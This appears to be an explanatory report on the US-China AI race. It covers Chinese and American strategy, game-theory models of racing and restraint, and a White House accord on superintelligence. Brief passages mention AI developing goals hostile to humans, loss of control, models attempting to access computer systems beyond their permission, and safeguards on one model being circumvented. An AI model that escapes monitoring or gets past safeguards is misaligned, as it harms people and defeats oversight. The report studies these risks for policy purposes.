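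Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues in *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical machines. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, for instance, store a model's numbers with fewer digits, a technique called quantization that can halve the memory a model needs with little loss of quality. Moonshot AI builds this into training. Open-weight releases bring in foreign users, including Airbnb, whose customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself. Three Chinese companies are expanding their robot taxi services to cities abroad, and several firms are racing to make thousands of humanoid robots.

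It is unclear how much of this difference is a choice. Chan says necessity drives part of it, because Chinese companies have less money and American controls limit their supply of chips. A company that cannot buy 100,000 of the best chips will naturally work on efficiency. If scarcity explains the whole difference, China will turn towards the American goal as soon as it has the hardware.

One decision by Beijing suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-range chip, the Chinese government restricted imports of it to protect domestic chip makers. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and expected the first country to reach it to dominate the rest, would have bought every H200 it could get. Beijing instead accepted having less computing power for now so that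 China could eventually stop depending on foreign chips, which makes sense in a long competition.

### Who created the race story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, makes a stronger claim than Kahl or Chan. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the race to AGI "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson instead describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of firms and one between the two countries.

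In 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed up with a history of who told the story of a US-China AI race and what they wanted, which one of them summarises in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

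Other companies used China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a proposed law on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. It even cited the rivalry to ask for looser copyright rules on training data. Soon after the essay came out, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

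This is good evidence that the race story is profitable. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" that wins American AI firms their government's patronage. But a story can be true even if people profit from it, and the companies use this one to argue for different policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell more. Transformer's article also covers groups on its own side, disclosing that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think tanks it credits with shaping Biden's chip controls.

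The case therefore has to rest on what China says and does. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds more like a useful tool than a rival to the human mind.

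Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up well if it is only about superintelligence. It would be wrong about AI competition in general, which China's State Council had already acknowledged in its 2017 plan. American alarm began with that plan.

### Chinese companies that want AGI

Chan names two exceptions to the picture of a practical-minded Chinese industry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, both talk about AGI as a goal. In June 2026, DeepSeek planned to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Z.AI planned to put the money from its Chinese stock-market listing toward developing AGI too.

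By November some Chinese companies were also discussing AI that improves itself, the step that matters most to the finish-line argument. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The post sums up these companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that human-level AI is coming but do not yet plan around artificial superintelligence (ASI) far beyond it.

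People can use the word AGI and have different aims. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, both believe that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. Zhu also doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. A laboratory that followed their advice would build robots, and people in Washington would think it had given up on AGI.

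Kimi K3 and its successors are the best evidence that Chinese firms want to reach the frontier, because training a model of that size is a deliberate choice. They are weaker evidence of a national plan. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that Beijing puts adoption first and backs an occasional large model to signal progress and keep Americans focused on the frontier. That possibility is hard to check, and Moonshot AI had a commercial reason to build K3, since customers pay for good models.

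### What a race to superintelligence would look like

A government that believed the AI race had a single finish line would probably act as the United States did during the Manhattan Project. It would hide its best work, put large sums into one or two teams, take control of them, and perhaps say very little in public.

China does not seem as secretive about AI as a country in a race would be. Rendall and colleagues find nothing close to the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese labs publish their models' weights and describe their methods in technical reports, which they probably would not do if China saw AI as a decisive weapon. There are some signs of caution, such as Reuters' report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. But followers have no lead to protect, so this openness is weaker evidence about China's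 aims than it would be if Chinese labs were ahead. The American labs that keep their strongest models in-house for months behave more like racers.

How China distributes its AI spending is better evidence of its goals than how much it spends. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying The New York Times. That averages less than $8 billion a year, a small fraction of what American private investors now supply. But the Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more in 2025, so the state could close much of the gap if it wanted to. At a technology park outside Beijing, the city offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, and hundreds of firms work there on chips, models and other technology. If China were racing to superintelligence, it would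 concentrate that computing power in the strongest lab.

The Chinese state directs AI development heavily, but mostly towards putting AI to use. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI at every level of the economy in a form they can monitor and steer. The Party's recommendations for the Five-Year Plan, quoted in ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), listed AI with a physical body among several industries of the future, alongside quantum technology, hydrogen and fusion energy, and 6G phones. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's chips, which any state-led attempt at AGI on the American model would require. A secret programme is possible, but it would be hard to hide at the necessary scale because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips.

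The American government also fails some of these tests. Rendall and colleagues observe that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay's forecasts, finds that they held up better on computing and energy than on politics, where Washington's commercial deals departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. American companies are racing to AGI with private money, and the government encourages them but has not taken charge of them.

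Statements are the easiest evidence to collect and to fake, and China's have begun to shift. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Engineers at leading Chinese labs told Mint that they still trailed the Americans by months or more, and some regarded an existential threat as remote. In mid-November, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* carried a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, since it announced no change of policy.

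The article might still be an early sign of the awakening that Aschenbrenner predicted, because the finish-line argument depends on an intelligence explosion. Party theorists who take that possibility seriously could conclude that China has to reach it first. In *Qiushi* they instead drew a lesson about the risk of losing control, though they did not call for anyone to slow down.

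## Why might the competition last, and what could end it?

The United States and China will probably compete over AI for as long as they distrust each other, because most of the forces behind the competition would survive the end of the current boom. Today's pace is less certain to last, because it depends on private investors who can withdraw their money and on two governments that seem to fear coming second more than they fear an accident. A decisive lead for one country, a financial bust, an agreement, or a split into two separate technology systems could each change the pace, but only a decisive lead would clearly end the rivalry, and that may never happen.

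### What keeps it going

Neither government can see clearly what the other is building. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments can each conclude from the same evidence that the other is about to overtake it, which makes the security dilemma harder to escape. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tighter American controls push a cornered China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

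Fear of dependence could also prolong the competition. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). A month later Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some Chinese AI. Either episode shows other governments that a supplier can cut them off, which gives them a reason to build their own models even if those models are worse.

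*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) diagrams how these pressures feed each other. A country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When one runs short, the country invests in more of it, and the new capacity creates demand that causes the next shortage. In a second loop, each country sees its rival's growing AI power as a threat and invests still more. Growth slows when the scarcest input runs out, so a country with plenty of chips can stall for lack of electricity. Each side can also attack the other's inputs. On 1 March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The diagram is not yet quantified, and Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that AI will become an instrument of national power, so their work explains how an arms race would develop without giving evidence that one will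 happen.

Domestic politics makes slowing down hard to defend. A president who restrained American AI companies would immediately take the blame for any Chinese gains, while few voters would notice an accident that the restraint had prevented. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that the four-year election cycle rewards short-term decisions that may go against a country's long-term interest. It is not clear that American voters are demanding a race, though. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly.

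The companies that profit from talk of a race are better organised than those voters. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Such talk can also bring about a race, because China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States already is.

### A race in numbers

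*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses a simple game to examine whether two countries in this position could stop racing if they wanted to. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal speed or to accelerate by neglecting safety. One country is certain to get AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers uncontrolled AI, misuse and war.

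Suppose, for illustration, that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that a country that restrains itself has a 25% chance of beating one that races. The table gives the average payoffs, with the United States first and China second.

| | Disaster cost of 1 | Disaster cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| US restrains, China races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| US races, China restrains | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
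| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the harm from a disaster is set at 1, racing gives the United States a payoff of 7 instead of 6 when China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 when China races. China faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

If the loss from a disaster, c, is 3, a country gets a payoff of 5 by racing against a restrained rival and 6 if both show restraint, so neither the US nor China wants to break mutual restraint. Mutual racing is also stable, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game becomes a stag hunt when c rises above (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.25 × 8 = 2 here.

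Restraint in a stag hunt needs trust. In the right-hand column, the United States should restrain itself only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will do the same. If the disaster cost were 5, 40% would be enough. Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification because neither country will hold back on a promise it cannot check.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real situation is of this second kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same assumptions make a race very dangerous, because it could end in great-power war or loss of control. A state that puts survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

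The forum post assumes that a country racing while its rival pauses either wins or loses control of its AI, and that nothing changes if neither builds. Racing alone then stops being attractive when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equal in size, it is 50%. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of disaster. On the nine-to-one assumption, researchers are therefore split roughly evenly over whether the chance of disaster is above the threshold. The beliefs of officials in Washington and Beijing matter most, but there is much less evidence about them.

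The post also quotes an opponent, Hunter Ash, who thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build a bomb without using it, and its rival can still retaliate. Ash thinks building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has paused can do nothing once its rival succeeds. The post replies that a worse loss does not affect the threshold. That is correct, but a worse loss does raise how much trust each side needs before it will pause, so Ash's worry still counts against an agreement.

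Some economists think governments give little weight to the risk of disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out disaster, and the prisoner's dilemma follows from that omission. Even under this formula, two equal countries that slowed down together would lose no security if each gave its rival's capability at least as much weight as its own.

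It is also possible that neither country wants mutual restraint. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players earn 2 points each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Safe development earns players more overall only when the accumulated risk of disaster can rise above about 13%. Falling behind also drove players to develop unsafely, which is a bad sign for a contest in which one country is already behind.

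### What repetition changes

Countries decide repeatedly whether to race, so each can watch the other and threaten to race if the other does. If both know which round is the last, the threat fails, because neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the last round will come, both can keep holding back as long as they value the future enough.

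AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues add a chance that AGI arrives in any given round, and smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. In the example in the left-hand column of the table, each country earns 1 point per round when both show restraint and 0.5 when both race, because racing requires heavy spending. A country that races alone earns 2, and the other gets nothing. Each country restrains itself until the other breaks the agreement, after which both race permanently.

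If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 points and breaking it about 11. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it 7.25. Breaking the agreement becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds about 41%. So restraint is easiest to sustain while both governments think AGI is far off, but that is also when they have the least reason to pursue restraint.

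*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and when the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, where the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Both equilibria are possible at intermediate levels of risk. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast research does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

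### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known account of how competition reduces safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so being safer slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

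A team gets a value of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, in equilibrium both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(2e), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, although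 neither team wants one.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always helps. More teams usually make things worse, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. The US and China together have at least half a dozen serious frontier developers, so the row for five teams may be more realistic than the rows for two.

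Knowing more about capabilities increases the danger because teams can tell when reducing safety would benefit them. If every team knows all the capabilities, a leader that is far ahead can take full safety precautions, but one that is barely ahead has to drop almost all of them.

Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, the opposite of Armstrong's result. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more attractive. Their model seems closer to the present race, in which companies revise their plans every few months and some keep their best models in-house. Openness between the two countries therefore probably helps, provided that each can act on what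 it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a rival's victory could be as bad as disaster but no worse. Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be worse than losing. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable if disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing is the best choice against a racing rival only if disaster is more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

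These results depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The comparison between cases is still useful. When the states are unequal, the leader is more willing to pause and the follower less willing, because the follower sees a chance to overtake.

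### A decisive lead

A rivalry can become less intense without ending. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons while remaining enemies, and two countries can keep competing after both cut their spending. Of the four possible changes, only a decisive lead could end the rivalry.

One country could win the race outright only if it had an intelligence explosion and its rival could not copy the results in time. Experts take the first condition seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. There is much less agreement that one country could keep the gains to itself, and Kahl, for example, expects neither side to win outright.

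The leader would also have to reach that point without provoking a war. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since both countries have nuclear weapons and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses games to study how a state nearing a decisive advantage could convince its rival that it would respect the rival's sovereignty, through costly signals such as commitments that limit its later choices. In the present race, such a promise would have to convince people who have just heard the leader say that whoever wins AI wins.

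### A financial bust

Private money pays for most of the American effort, so the race's present speed depends on investors' confidence. That confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% in a day, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The main index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November close.

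Share prices have fallen a lot, but so far there has been no bust, in which companies would cancel data centres and AI developers could no longer raise money to cover their losses. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years. Those commitments would keep construction going for a while after confidence had gone, but they would also make a later collapse worse. Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Share prices suggest that investors doubt the returns but do not expect a general collapse, though they have been poor predictors of collapses before.

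A bust would probably hurt the United States more than China. Al Majalla reports that China was preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for AI and data centres, in which state-backed bodies would play a much larger role than they do in America. That is about $59 billion a year, or a fifth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The Chinese state can keep paying when private investors stop. American federal contracts for AI came to just over $7 billion in 2026, so Washington would have to spend many times more to replace lost private money. It might well try, because a government that believes it is in a race for dominance has a strong reason to rescue the leading companies.

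In RAND's repeated-game model, a bust lowers the return from racing while both sides wait for AGI, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But each side would still gain from being first and fear its rival. Companies would still own their chips and models, and cheap second-hand computing power could help new entrants. The rivalry would most likely become slower and more state-led, with a smaller American lead in compute.

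### An agreement

An agreement can hold only if each country has time to respond when the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how this time shrinks during a pause in AI development. Both countries keep adding chips, so the later a country secretly restarts, the faster it can move. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it restarted after two years.

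A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and below 6.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, the warning time falls that low after about 19 months. If both countries also do matched and verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last almost 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would therefore require far cheaper monitoring or much faster responses. The exact months depend on assumed payoffs and are only illustrative, but the warning time would shrink for the same reason in any pause that lets compute grow.

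A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so the American advantage in chips gives Washington more time to respond and makes an agreement to pause safer for it. China may not want to sign, because a pause would keep it in second place. The follower that Roussel and colleagues describe keeps racing while the leader pauses for the same reason.

Researchers disagree widely about the prospects for cooperation. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could break out of one too easily. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is both preferable and strategically sound, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for it. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September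 falls far short of a pause. A limited agreement on safety seems much more likely than a pause, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. Such an agreement might not end the competition. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and the rivalry continued.

### Two separate systems

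A split between American and Chinese AI technology has already begun. A few years ago, according to Al Majalla, companies and governments could combine American and Chinese components as they liked, but the US and China now make this harder. For a complete split, China would need to supply its own advanced chips in large numbers, and it still depends mostly on American-designed ones. Chinese models would also have to improve without learning from American ones. Other countries would face pressure to choose a side, though many are trying not to.

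Gan's model suggests that a split would at first favour the leader. In its calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so cutting that flow would make the follower take longer to catch up. The effect would weaken if the follower built up its own research. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 suggest it is prepared to make some sacrifices to do so.

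Neither country would then have to fear that the other could cut off its supplies, and disputes over smuggled chips and copied models would matter less. Each government would still fear the other gaining a decisive lead, and would know less about the other's progress. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, expect the AGI race to intensify as the wider competition between the two countries does. Two countries closed off from each other could spend less on competing for each other's markets and still race harder towards AGI, because neither could check whether the other had slowed down.

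## How has the race changed American and Chinese national strategy?

The rivalry has changed both countries' strategies most in chips, technology exports and open-weight models. American deregulation and China's drive to put AI into factories would probably have gone ahead without the rivalry, because both have strong domestic causes. The two strategies have also become more alike. Washington now promotes open models and pays closer attention to what its companies build, and Beijing has begun to support the giant computing clusters that frontier models need.

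### America's action plan

The Trump administration set out its strategy in its July 2025 action plan, which is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Officials wanted the United States to have the most powerful AI systems and to lead in using them. They thought slow adoption was a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good models, and wanted a "try-first" culture in American industry. None of their recommendations mentions AGI, so the written strategy is much less about reaching a finish line than Trump's speeches suggest.

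Agencies were to speed up innovation by repealing rules that held AI back and considering a state's AI laws before giving it federal money for AI. They were to speed up data centre construction by exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, opening federal land to them and stopping power stations from closing early. Abroad, the Commerce Department was to help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to friendly countries, while tightening the controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Officials wrote that leaving foreign demand unmet would be an "unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals.

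The best evidence on the plan's results comes from the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of all 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026 the government had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Nine were in progress, and the Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public records. Some recommendations counted as complete once an agency published a document. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for data centres in a first round, but the Wilson Center found no finished data centre, new power supply or shorter permitting time that it could attribute to the plan. Companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres over the same period, so the plan has contributed little to the building boom so far.

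The export programme is at a similar stage. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, but by late August it had not publicly named any package it would support, and the Wilson Center found no federal financing for any.

American diplomats also present these exports as a way for other countries to become independent. At a summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June, 35 countries signed a statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply of chips and minerals. That month Washington also undercut the promise of independence by briefly banning foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest model. It had a security reason, since Anthropic's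 partners had found ways around the model's safeguards.

### Voluntary rules for American companies

In the action plan, officials promised not to interfere with states that passed "prudent" AI laws. But five months later, on 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money (Mondaq, *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework*). In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states in charge of matters such as child protection and zoning.

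The federal government then began to ask more of the companies itself. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the models' hacking abilities prompted the order. The government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and on 9 September a coalition of advocates including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

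On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and any attempt by a model to get into computer systems it should not touch.
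2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that people fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

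Nobody can enforce these commitments in court, though Trump called them "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD came to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. AI companies also made voluntary promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and kept them unevenly. The new deadlines will make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the auditors report to the board, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found. The signatories accept that the government may eventually turn the commitments into law.

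Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It is due to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its members may consider whether AI labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The same article reports Democrats' complaint that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards.

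In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said that officials will not simply wait for companies to report on their own safety work. He also argued against slowing AI development, because America's adversaries would carry on. Officials are therefore willing to ask for audits, but the rivalry keeps them from asking for anything they think would lose the United States its lead.

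### China's plan to use AI everywhere

The American action plan has no numerical targets for the use of AI, whereas Chinese officials have set many. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, is a plan by China's cabinet, the State Council, to use AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The cabinet wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Phones and cars with built-in AI count as smart devices, so people who replace their old phones will bring China closer to these targets whether or not AI improves its hospitals and factories.

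Eight Chinese government bodies issued a programme for AI in factories in January 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets goals for 2027 that include 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 example uses for other companies to copy. It encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models. Large state-owned companies are to try out AI in their own plants first. The programme also includes test sites, training grounds and demonstration production lines for humanoid robots.

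These programmes are now part of China's five-year plan, the main planning document that guides ministries and local governments until 2030. The legislature approved it on 12 March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). Embodied AI (AI with a physical body) is a target industry, and the state has also set up a venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI, robotics and other emerging technologies (Gruzer, *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, 2026). Gruzer expects robots to ease the labour shortages that come with an ageing population.

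Specialists disagree about how strongly the five-year plan commits to AI. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet*, calls the plan an "all-in embrace" of AI because planners have tied it to policy on industry, energy, data and education. In Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentator found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring models that March. Both can be right, because the planners want AI in almost every part of the economy but do not promise to build the world's strongest model.

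China's results are harder to judge than America's because the first targets are not due until 2027. Chinese companies already lead in several uses of AI, including humanoid robots, but much of that lead comes from an industrial base that existed before these programmes.

Self-reliance is the other half of China's strategy. The ministries want a "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies by 2027, and list those they want Chinese companies to master, from high-end training chips to operating systems for AI data centres. In the five-year plan, the leadership promises "extraordinary measures" for self-reliance, a phrase that Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* highlights. For now, this goal conflicts with the adoption targets, because AI agents in factories need chips and the government limits imports of some of the best ones.

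Chinese companies also face binding rules at home. The government reviews AI models before public release, whereas in the United States this happens only if the company agrees. The State Council has promised to refine AI laws and to "optimize" the system under which companies undergo security assessments and file their services with regulators. Ministries also want a graded management system for AI agents and are exploring ways to register them and verify their identities. These rules add work for companies that are trying to catch up, so Beijing does not put speed above everything else.

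### Open models as state policy

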